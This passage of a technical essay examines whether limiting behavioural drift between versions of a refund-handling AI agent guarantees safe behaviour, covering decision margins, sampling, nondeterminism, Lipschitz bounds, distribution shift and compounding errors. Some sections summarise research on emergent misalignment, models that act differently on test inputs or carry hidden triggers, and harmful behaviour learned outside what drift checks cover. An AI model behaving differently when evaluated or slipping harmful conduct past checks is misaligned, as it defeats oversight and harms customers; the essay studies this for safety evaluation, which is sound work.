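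The company can also create a margin by sending claims with scores between 0.495 and 0.505 to an employee. A drift of at most 0.01 then cannot turn an automatic refusal into an automatic payment. Employees would have to review up to 4% of claims, or 800 a day, and an update could still move a claim from review to automatic payment.

Rare harms make the margin argument harder to use. All of the flipped decisions might be unauthorised refunds, so a limit of 8% is too loose for a company that now makes one such refund in a million requests. Limiting flips to one in a million by the same reasoning would require e to be at most 0.000000125. The company would do better to examine the harmful cases directly. If every request that policy says to refuse scores below 0.4, a drift of 0.01 cannot cause an unauthorised refund. But someone then has to identify those requests, and a drift bound was attractive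 because it didn't require that.

Experiments on game-playing agents suggest that narrow margins are common. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. In a widely used agent for Atari games, a single training update, computed from 32 recorded moves, changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. In a second, quite different agent, the average was about 6%. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000.

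Schaul and colleagues then trained agents with a method that artificially lowers the values of all but the best action. This widened the gap between the values of the top two actions, and churn fell substantially, as the margin argument predicts. Churn also fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They attribute churn mainly to noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state.

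Much of the churn did no visible damage. Late in training, updates still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states, though the agents' scores had stopped changing. Sometimes the choice of action makes no difference, as when a falling character will land in the same place whichever button the player presses. Several routes may also lead to the same goal. These results suggest that not every changed decision is harmful. However, the average score could stay flat even if a rare but serious mistake had become more common.

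Limiting churn may also slow learning. Schaul and colleagues found that churn helped their agents explore, and that performance often collapsed when they removed both churn and deliberate random moves. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) instead treats churn as a problem and proposes ways to reduce it. It describes a loop in which unintended changes in estimated values alter the policy, and the altered policy biases later estimates.

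### Drawing the decision at random

An agent can instead choose at random, with better options more likely. Language models normally work this way. For each possible next token the model computes a number called a logit, and it picks token i, whose logit is z_i, with probability

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j),

where j runs over all tokens. Taking logarithms gives

ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ exp(z_j).

Suppose an update moves every logit by at most h. The first term on the right then moves by at most h. The update multiplies every term in the sum by a factor between exp(−h) and exp(h), so the logarithm of the sum also moves by at most h. The log-probability of any token therefore moves by at most 2h.

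With h = 0.05, no option becomes more than about 1.105 times as probable (exp(0.1)). Because this is a bound on the likelihood ratio, it also protects against rare harms. Capping h at 0.34 stops any option's probability from doubling. The guarantee covers one choice, but a reply contains many, so the permitted factors multiply as the reply gets longer.

The drawback is that two customers with identical claims may get different answers, and the agent will sometimes take an option it rates as worse. The formula also never gives any token a probability of zero, so a forbidden action remains possible unless separate code blocks it.

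Lowering the temperature makes the agent more consistent but weakens the guarantee. At temperature T, the model divides its logits by T before applying the formula, so the largest factor becomes exp(2h/T). With h still at 0.05, the factor can reach about 2.7 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 22,000 at 0.01. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding and the guarantee disappears.

The company must also bound every logit, including those of tokens that never appear in its log. Many systems discard all but the most probable tokens before sampling. This brings back a threshold, because a small change in a token's logit can decide whether the token is kept or discarded.

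### The same model at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that greedy decoding can produce different outputs even when nobody has updated the model. The researchers asked an open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, to describe Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per response. They got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two independent runs would match less than 8% of the time.

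All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of addition. The reply a user receives can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

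When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later implementation, compared with 61.5% for the original. Higher numerical precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found that 32-bit arithmetic made results much more reproducible than 16-bit formats.

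Outputs can differ in wording and still express the same decision. Both answers about Feynman, for example, are true, since Queens is part of New York City. But the variation can also change whether an answer is correct. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs.

Rounding also affects the drift check. If the company compared texts generated at temperature zero, an agent could appear very different from an exact copy of itself. Comparing probabilities reduces the problem but does not remove it. Thinking Machines Lab also measured the KL divergence between the probabilities computed by a model's training software and by its sampling software, with nominally the same weights in both. In a stable run, the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. That is about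 five times the cap of 0.0002 in the refund example. The company would need to measure how far an unchanged agent appears to drift before setting a cap.

### Similar text, different effects

An agent with tools often writes commands, and some proposals measure drift by comparing their text. Suppose the refund agent releases a customer's refund by removing a hold on the order from the company's database:

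`DELETE FROM refund_holds WHERE order_id = 58213;`

After an update it writes:

`DELETE FROM refund_holds WHERE order_id != 58213;`

The two commands differ by one character out of about 50. The exclamation mark turns "equals" into "does not equal", so the new command releases every held refund except the one the old command releases.

The Goal Drift Index (GDI) of Sahoo and colleagues would barely register this change. With the weights they obtained, it is

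GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

The semantic part is (1 − s)/2, where s is the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings. The lexical part compares token frequencies using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 1. The structural part averages the relative changes in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1. The distributional part is the Wasserstein distance between two collections of embeddings, which is the minimum average distance that the points of one collection must be moved to match the other.

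If the two commands are split into tokens at spaces, the lexical part is 1/7, or about 0.14. With four structural features, of which only length changes, the structural part is about 0.005. The other parts depend on the embedding model. If the cosine similarity is 0.95, the embeddings have length 1, and the collection of recent responses as a whole has moved as far as this one, the semantic part is 0.025 and the distributional part is about 0.32. The index is then about 0.12, far below the 0.44 threshold at which Sahoo and colleagues' system stops.

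A harmless rewrite can score higher. If the agent replaces a one-line message with a longer bulleted list that shares no words with it, the lexical part is 1 and three of the four structural features reach their cap. Those two parts alone add about 0.28 to the score, even if the customer learns the same thing from both messages.

Sahoo and colleagues sketch a proof that their index is Lipschitz. Their Proposition 1 states that

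|Δ(y, y′) − Δ(u, u′)| ≤ L (d(y, u) + d(y′, u′)),

where Δ is the measured drift between two responses and d is a distance between responses. Setting both u and u′ equal to y makes the second drift zero, which leaves

Δ(y, y′) ≤ L d(y, y′).

A small change in the response therefore produces a small measured drift. A drift bound needs the converse, that a small measured drift implies a small change in what the response does, but the proposition doesn't support this. For example, an index that always returned zero would satisfy the proposition with L = 0 but wouldn't detect any change in the response.

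The index has some empirical support, because Sahoo and colleagues calibrated its weights and threshold to match experts' judgements of which responses had drifted substantially, using 18 tasks with three cycles each. But the experts were labelling drift, and a reader who missed the exclamation mark would label the two database commands as nearly identical.

In the main experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B revised its answers to 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. Each cycle gave the model a new prompt based on feedback about its last answer but left its weights unchanged. The system also checked explicit constraints, such as valid code and no fabricated facts.

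| Task type | Quality before | Quality after | Mean GDI | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 violations on the truthfulness tasks, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. The mean drift for those tasks was well under the threshold of 0.44, so an acceptable average did not rule out the failures the constraints were meant to catch. The averages do not show whether the violating answers had high drift. The count also does not show that revision caused the violations, because the model may have fabricated facts from the start.

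The experiment gives only weak evidence that the safeguards work. Sahoo and colleagues expect self-improvement to drift further without the safeguards, but they report no comparison to test this. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another.

Another proposition about drift over many cycles assumes that drift changes by at most a constant times the change in an answer's quality score. Under this assumption, an answer that changed its meaning but kept its score could add no drift. The proposition also implies that drift grows only with the square root of the number of cycles when quality is not improving on average. But the proof adds up the absolute sizes of the changes in quality, and that sum grows in proportion to the number of cycles.

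Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a system designed to evade the index might succeed, and they call their framework necessary but insufficient. For the refund agent, a more direct check would be to run both commands on a copy of the database and compare the results. This would catch the exclamation mark, but the company would have to build the copy and decide which differences matter.

### When another language model makes the decision

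In some agents, one language model summarises the case and another reads the summary and calls the refund system. The constant L is then a property of the second model, which is almost certainly a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that self-attention, the central component of a standard transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text. The weights depend on products of the vectors, so changing one vector changes both the weights and the vectors being averaged.

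The problem appears in a simple case where each token's value is a single number. Let the layer's output for a token with value x be the average of all the values, with each value v weighted in proportion to exp(xv). Suppose the text has three tokens with values 0, M and −M. The output for the token at 0 is 0. Moving that token to a tiny value δ changes its output by about δ(2M² + 1)/3. The layer therefore multiplies the change by about 67 when M = 10 and by about 6,667 when M = 100. M has no upper limit, so this factor is unbounded.

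*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is not a serious limitation in practice, because a model's possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded. Self-attention has a finite constant on bounded inputs. Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that we can know a constant exists without knowing its size, and that a very large one is no help. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that known bounds for self-attention grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

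Stacking layers makes matters worse, because their constants multiply. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for the total error when someone replaces the blocks of a transformer with approximations:

total change ≤ Σ ε_i × (product of the constants of all later blocks),

where ε_i is the error in block i. The same reasoning applies when an update alters the blocks. If each of 24 blocks has a constant of 1 and changes by 0.001, the output changes by at most 0.024. If each has a constant of 2, the change in the first block alone could grow to about 8,400 by the end. *BlockCert* concedes that nobody can currently prove a constant of 1 for every block of a real transformer, so its guarantee has to assume suitable constants.

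Researchers can instead build transformers with small Lipschitz constants. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot products in self-attention with squared distances and proved a finite bound on this constant, though the bound still grows with the length of the text. In small models that predicted text one character at a time, the change reduced accuracy only slightly.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried this at a larger scale. After every training step they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector, and removed or rescaled other components that can magnify changes. A 145-million-parameter model with a guaranteed constant of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the limits until the guaranteed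 constant reached 10²⁶⁴. With that constant, guaranteeing that a decision changes by less than 0.01 would require a drift of less than 10⁻²⁶⁶, far smaller than any positive number 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

The true constant may be much lower than the bound, which Newhouse and colleagues obtained by combining worst cases layer by layer. The model seemed to operate far from those worst cases. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for large networks. The bound is too large to certify the model's decisions, but it is not evidence that the model is highly unstable.

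Smaller networks can have lower Lipschitz bounds without losing accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of about 7,619. Fooling the classifier with the lower bound required larger deliberate distortions of the images.

Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives, roughly, a distance within which no change in the input can alter the decision. A small constant does not by itself make this distance large. Dividing all of a model's scores by 10 divides both the constant and every gap between scores by 10, so the highest-scoring option and the distance stay the same. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer with a proven constant of 1 for changes to one token's vector when the rest of the text stays fixed. But according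 to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, no transformer yet has certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images.

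## From reference inputs to deployment

The company measures drift on requests it has already received, but any future unauthorised refund will be issued in response to a new request. The argument therefore needs its third premise, that the reference inputs represent deployment. If they represent it only roughly, a weaker guarantee may still hold, and its strength depends on how the reference inputs differ from those in deployment.

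### The frequency-ratio rule

Let r(x) be the frequency of request x in the reference distribution, u(x) its frequency in deployment, and δ(x) the total variation distance between the two versions' replies to it. The average drift in deployment is

Σ u(x) δ(x) = Σ [u(x)/r(x)] r(x) δ(x).

Let C be the largest value of u(x)/r(x). Frequencies and distances are never negative, so replacing every ratio with C cannot lower the sum. Therefore

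average drift in deployment ≤ C × average drift on the reference distribution.

The two sides of the bound are equal when all the drift falls on requests with the largest ratio. The quantilizer's cost guarantee has the same proof, with replies in place of requests and 1/q in place of C.

Suppose requests for gift-card refunds make up 0.01% of the company's log. The company then starts selling gift cards in supermarkets, and these requests rise to 5% of the total, so C is 500. An update completely changes the agent's replies to these requests (a distance of 1) but doesn't change its other replies. The average drift is 0.0001 on the log but 0.05 in deployment, where the update affects 1,000 of the 20,000 requests a day.

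This update easily passes a cap of 0.01 on average drift. With C = 500, that cap guarantees only that average drift in deployment is at most 5, which is vacuous. To guarantee an average of at most 0.01 in deployment, the company would have to cap average drift on the log at 0.00002.

A change in the mix of requests can also cause harm without any update. The old version makes one unauthorised refund per million logged requests. If all of those refunds involve gift cards, the same version will make 500 per million requests in deployment, or ten a day, even though functional drift is zero. Applying the anchor's good record to deployment therefore depends on the third premise, just as applying the drift measurement does.

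### What a sample can miss

The company tests 10,000 requests, so treat the full log as the reference distribution and those requests as a random sample from it. On average the sample contains one gift-card request. The probability that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

In that case the measured drift is exactly zero. Reducing the chance of missing gift cards to 1% would take about 46,000 requests.

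If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for this by weighting each request by u(x)/r(x). Across samples, the weighted estimate averages to the true value of 0.05, but a single gift-card request now adds 500/10,000, or 0.05. The estimate will be zero in 37% of samples, 0.05 in another 37%, and at least 0.10 in the remaining 26%.

When C is large, finding no drift in a sample guarantees little about deployment. If none of n sampled requests shows drift, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3/n of the log has drifted, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. For 10,000 requests the limit is 0.0003, and multiplying by 500 gives 0.15 for deployment. The company would need 150,000 requests without drift to lower the deployment limit to 0.01.

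The company could instead choose the sample by type, taking 50 requests from each of 200 types. As long as the requests within each type stay the same, the average drift in deployment cannot exceed the average for the worst type, however the mix changes, so the company does not need to know C. But each type has a much smaller sample. If none of a type's 50 requests shows drift, the company can be 95% confident only that the type's average drift is at most about 6%.

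### Requests that the log does not contain

If the log has no gift-card requests, u(x)/r(x) is infinite and the rule gives no bound. An edit to the agent's gift-card code could change every reply to those requests and still have zero drift on every logged request.

The change in average drift is still limited by how common the new requests are. Because drift is scored between 0 and 1, its average differs between two distributions of inputs by at most the total variation distance between them. If gift cards make up 5% of deployment and the other requests keep their old proportions, the average drift in deployment is at most 0.05 more than on the log. This limits how many customers meet the changed agent, but not how the agent treats them. Unauthorised refunds could still become 50,000 times as common.

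Customers rarely write the same message twice, so almost every future request is missing from the log if only exact matches count. Even for messages that could appear in both distributions, the ratio grows quickly with length. If each of 100 words is 5% more probable in deployment than in the log, given the words before it, the whole message is about 130 times as probable. The company therefore has to group requests into types before it can use the rule, and then assume that the average drift within each type is the same for logged and future requests.

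New products and seasonal demand can break that assumption. So can the agent's own actions, since customers may ask for more once they learn that it pays readily. Some models can also tell test inputs from real ones, and some have hidden triggers. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models answered standard test questions acceptably but behaved badly when questions resembled certain training data.

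### Distances between requests

Another approach replaces frequencies with distances. Suppose the company represents each request as a point, as an embedding does, and assumes that nearby requests have similar drift. Formally, δ has Lipschitz constant L. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the average distance between partners in the closest possible pairing of logged and deployment requests. The drifts of two partners differ by at most L times the distance between them, and averaging over all the pairs gives

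average drift in deployment ≤ average drift on the reference distribution + L × W.

No request has to appear in both distributions.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, use a bound of this form for an agent's failures. Their system sits on top of an agent that looks up documents and calls tools. It gives each step of a run a risk score between 0 and 1, combines these into a score for the whole run, and accepts the run if that score is at most a threshold λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by sending the case to a person. A loss is a run that the system accepts and that turns out to have failed. From n past runs with known outcomes, the system chooses the largest λ for which

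(1 + number of losses)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target risk. With 1,000 past runs and a target of 0.08, the chosen threshold may allow at most 79 losses. If the next run is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally probable, its chance of being a loss is at most α, apart from a small error because the system tries only a finite list of thresholds.

When the inputs shift, runs are no longer exchangeable, so Opoku and Banahene give more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. They assume that the expected loss differs by at most L × W between the two distributions. After they allow for how few past runs may be relevant, the guarantee becomes α + L × W with high probability.

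Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that after a shift, no method can certify the same level of risk without some assumption linking the old distribution to the new one. The gift-card example shows why. One update changes every reply to a gift-card request, and another changes none. If the log contains no such requests, both updates produce identical measurements, so no calculation on the log can distinguish them.

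Estimating L from the log does not solve the problem. Suppose the gift-card requests lie 0.1 from the nearest logged requests. Drift rises from 0 to 1 over that distance, so L is at least 10. Moving 5% of requests by 0.1 gives W = 0.005. With L = 10, the bound is 0.05, which equals the actual rise in average drift. But every logged request has zero drift, so the company would estimate L as zero and predict no rise.

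Opoku and Banahene estimate L from past runs by comparing failure rates between windows of 60 runs. They use the 90th percentile of the slopes, about 0.25, which leaves out the steepest tenth. In place of W, they use the distance between the average positions of the old and new runs, which is never greater than W and can be much smaller. For example, if half the requests move one way and half move equally far the opposite way, the average position doesn't change.

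Both shortcuts could underestimate the margin, but even the estimates were too large to certify anything useful. On a benchmark with a deliberate shift, the median margin, including the allowance for sample size, was 0.675, while the target risk was 0.08. The measured risk was only 0.003, but the system had intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a warning that past runs no longer support strong claims, which is reasonable.

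Their test with a running agent shows what can happen when a threshold does not account for a shift. The agent answered questions from a public set of text passages, sometimes using a counting tool. In the second half, the right passages became harder to find and more questions needed the tool. A fixed threshold on the whole-run score led to losses in 22.9% of runs, nearly three times the target. The adaptive version kept losses to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of runs. Only accepted runs can count as losses, but the loss rate is a share of all runs, so about 40% of the runs the adaptive version accepted had failed.

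### Drift on a new task and forgetting elsewhere

Neither rule can be completed from the log alone, so the third premise partly depends on how real models behave. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different inputs, so an update that changes its behaviour a lot on one kind of input may tend to change it on others too. Drift on a reference set could therefore help predict drift on inputs outside that set.

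Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found good evidence for this in *RL's Razor*, a study of forgetting, which is the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples), measured KL divergence only on inputs from the new task, and then tested the models on unrelated tasks.

Their most controlled experiment used a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to classify pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could reach full accuracy with many different outputs, some much closer to its original ones than others. A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing.

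To test whether KL was more than correlated with forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Training on those labels gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that they observed.

The relationship was weaker but still clear in language models. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with many training settings, and tested it on six general benchmarks. KL divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Other measures, including how much the weights changed, predicted forgetting less consistently, which supports measuring drift in the function.

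Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, even when both performed equally well on the new task. It did so without any explicit penalty on drift. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it generated, so training mostly moves probability among replies that were already fairly likely.

Given these results, low drift on the log is mildly reassuring about ordinary performance on the company's other requests, but much less informative about rare harms. Shenfeld and colleagues measured average accuracy on benchmarks, which could stay the same even if a one-in-a-million mistake became a hundred times as common. Their formula also uses KL(old‖new), the direction that gives almost no weight to replies the old version rarely gave. A curve fitted to one task and one set of benchmarks may not hold for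 another, so the company would have to fit its own.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can also cause harmful behaviour on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case, described in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and one answer suggested self-harm.

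Kaczér and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained separate copies, each on about 5,400 subtly harmful answers in one of four domains, and then asked 24 open-ended questions on general subjects. Another language model scored the answers. The share scored as misaligned rose from 0.08% before training to 25.29% after training on harmful legal answers.

The researchers then repeated the training with a drift penalty added to the objective. The penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the training examples.

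| Training domain | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Training domain, no penalty | Training domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01% | 0.38% | 51.60% | 25.69% |
| Legal | 25.29% | 2.21% | 22.73% | 8.73% |
| Medical | 19.75% | 1.58% | 51.73% | 35.77% |
| Security | 26.25% | 2.04% | 16.83% | 6.57% |

The percentages are the shares of misaligned answers. Although the penalty never used the general questions, it reduced misalignment on them by 90% to 92%. As in the forgetting experiments, limiting how much the model changed on one set of inputs also limited its change on another. The penalty worked less well on the training domain, where misalignment fell by 31% to 62%.

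Each figure comes from a single run. The penalty did not restore the original model's behaviour, since general misalignment remained about 5 to 28 times its rate before training. The effect also depends on what the penalty measures. When Kaczér and colleagues instead penalised changes in the model's internal activations on the training examples, 26.75% of general answers were still misaligned after the legal training.

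The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. The researchers invented an algebra task in which the usual symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division exchanged meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the three versions with exchanged symbols, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached at most 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the penalised model did slightly better than the ordinary one (44.55% compared with 41.60%). The results probably differ because the algebra task requires the model to depart further from replies to which it already assigns high probability.

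Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads widely but unevenly across questions. They also found moderate to high overlap between the changes in a model's internal activations on training prompts and those on evaluation prompts. This suggests that the model makes partly the same internal change on both, which would help explain why a penalty on one set affects the other. Activations recorded before the narrow training could also be used to predict which questions would get worse answers after it. A company might be able to use such predictions to choose what to test.

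*An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026) reproduces the effect but reports that it is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of it may come from features of the datasets and the choice of evaluation. Internal drift rose and fell during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. If that result holds generally, the size of an internal change is a poor guide to whether the model is becoming less aligned. The dispute is about how stable and deep the effect is. Even a brittle effect would matter to a company that deploys the agent while the effect lasts.

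### Penalising drift outside the training domain

Kaczér and colleagues measured drift on the examples that were changing the model. A company that checks a standard log may instead measure low drift while the model changes a lot in some domain that the log leaves out.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Selective Generalization*. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and penalised its KL divergence from the original model on about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest replies. They wanted to confine the harmful behaviour to medicine, as a controlled version of cases where a behaviour is valuable in one setting and dangerous in others. The KL penalty was one of the two methods, out of seven, that best combined medical misalignment with good general conduct. Mixing the 300 examples into the training data improved general conduct only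 when the researchers gave them extra weight, and that extra weight made the model learn less of the medical behaviour.

The result is encouraging for protecting a model's behaviour on the reference inputs and similar ones, but it is close to a direct counterexample to the claim that a drift bound limits behaviour everywhere. The training deliberately kept drift low on the reference examples, and the model still learned to give harmful advice in the domain they did not cover. The same could happen to the refund agent if its nightly training rewarded generous gift-card refunds while a penalty limited changes to its replies to logged requests.

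Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues also used a KL penalty to suppress general misalignment, but that a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. Soligo and colleagues also found that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in only one domain. A limit on parameter change could therefore favour general misalignment, which is more dangerous.

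How far the protection extends depends on how closely the reference inputs resemble the inputs at risk. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors. In the training data, users were right whenever they asked the model to check their answer. The model improved at arithmetic but also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. Examples of the model correcting mistakes about capital cities did not protect it on questions about divisors; only corrections about divisors did. The results varied widely between runs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

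The pattern was easier to see in a simpler test. The researchers taught a model to assign colours to points, using a rule that depended on a word given with each point. The words came from seven categories, including foods, animals and positive emotions. They then reversed the colours for positive emotions only, and accuracy in every other category fell to zero. When they added examples with one food word to the training data, the model gave the right colours for that word but still failed on other foods. With five words from a category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too. It recovered most slowly for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the positive emotions.

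The test added examples to the training data instead of using a KL penalty, but it shows how a reference set can stop representing other inputs. A check on that single food word would have found almost no drift, although the model now failed on nearly everything outside the new training data. The company should therefore measure drift on a separate sample that the training process never sees, not on the requests it uses to restrain the update. The sample should include extra requests close in meaning to whatever the update was supposed to change.

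### Widening the reference set

If the company cannot obtain future requests, it can try to simulate them. In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They fine-tuned CLIP models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested them on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on shifted ones such as paintings and sketches.

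Their method makes randomly distorted copies of the training images and penalises the average squared distance between the old and new models' outputs on those copies. A second penalty encourages the new model to treat an image and its distorted copy alike. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32, one of the CLIP models.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy on shifted images |
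|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.34% | 49.79% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.17% | 45.39% |
| Fine-tuning with both penalties | 78.98% | 52.17% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model on the pictures it trained on and made it worse on the others. The first penalty, which limits drift from the original model, alone restored accuracy on shifted images to about its original level. The second penalty alone raised it only to 48.5%. The protection extended beyond the inputs that the researchers simulated, since random distortions do not turn photographs into sketches. Yuan and colleagues found similar gains in two other CLIP models.

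Staying close to the original model cannot explain all of the benefit. On wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, the original ViT-B/32 was right 12.89% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 60.15%, and the full method raised it to 72.49%. Staying close to such a poor model has little value in itself, so the distorted images and the second penalty probably helped in other ways, perhaps by making the model less sensitive to irrelevant details.

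The refund company could build a similar set by rewriting logged requests with different products and amounts, and adding requests for products it has not launched yet. It could then measure drift separately on the original and altered requests, so that averaging does not hide a large change in a small group. If the altered set includes gift cards, the check can detect the update described earlier. If nobody thought to simulate a type of request, the company would again have to assume that it resembles the requests it did test.

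## How small changes grow over a long task

The company's log contains conversations between customers and the old version. A customer's fifth message responds to four replies from that version. If the new version words its second reply differently, the customer may write something else, and the conversation may reach a point that isn't in the log. The company can't learn what the new version does from there by replaying the logged messages. The argument's fourth premise is that such differences stay small until the end of the task.

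*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) simulates a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's planner predicts the pedestrian's path without allowing for this reaction, and keeps the car outside a zone around the prediction. The zone should contain the real path at least 90% of the time. With a radius fitted once and then kept, it almost never contained the whole path. Refitting the radius each round with data from the previous plan also failed in the early rounds, because each new plan changed how the pedestrian moved. The zone met its target only when the researchers enlarged it to allow for both the recorded errors and the change of plan.

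The loop matters less in some settings. In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others, and even the methods that ignored how a new plan would affect the other aircraft avoided every collision. The other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions, and their behaviour changed little when the quadcopter's plan changed.

### Growth with the square of the horizon

Suppose a conversation lasts T turns and each turn has a cost between 0 and 1. An agent could use the new version for the first t turns and the old version after that. This agent is the old version when t = 0 and the new version when t = T. Raising t by one changes which version acts at a single turn, so the difference in total cost between the two versions is the sum of the effects of these T changes.

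This is the performance difference theorem, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002 and Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, restate. For a task of fixed length it becomes

J(new) − J(old) = Σ (average of A over the new version's histories and actions at turn t),

where J is the expected total cost. The advantage A is the extra cost of taking an action at turn t instead of letting the old version choose, if the old version acts from then on.

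The theorem is exact, but it averages over the new version's histories, and the log contains only the old version's. The company can reverse the order, with the old version acting first and the new one taking over. The histories then come from the log. However, each single-turn effect now depends on how the new version behaves for the rest of the conversation, so a bound has to assume the worst. If the average total variation distance at each turn is at most ε, handing over at turn t instead of the next turn adds at most ε(T − t + 1) to the expected cost. Summing over all turns gives

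J(new) − J(old) ≤ ε T(T + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.001, expected cost rises by at most 0.21 over a 20-turn conversation and at most 0.82 over a 40-turn conversation, so doubling the length almost quadruples the bound. An agent can come close to the bound if it makes one wrong promise and spends every later turn defending it.

The same growth appears in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded behaviour. When the program can be penalised at every step, the standard bound on how much worse it does than the expert grows with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) report in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed this bound to be tight, up to a constant factor, in tasks with only three states.

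The growth is slower if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the old version could take over after any single turn by the new version and keep the difference in total loss to at most 2. The theorem in its original order then gives a bound of 2Tε, or 0.04 for 20 turns, but ε must now limit drift on the new version's histories. An imitation-learning method called DAgger handles this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. A human expert's time is expensive, but here the expert is the old version, so the company could run the new version in a small trial and replay those conversations through the old one.

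### Trust Region Masking

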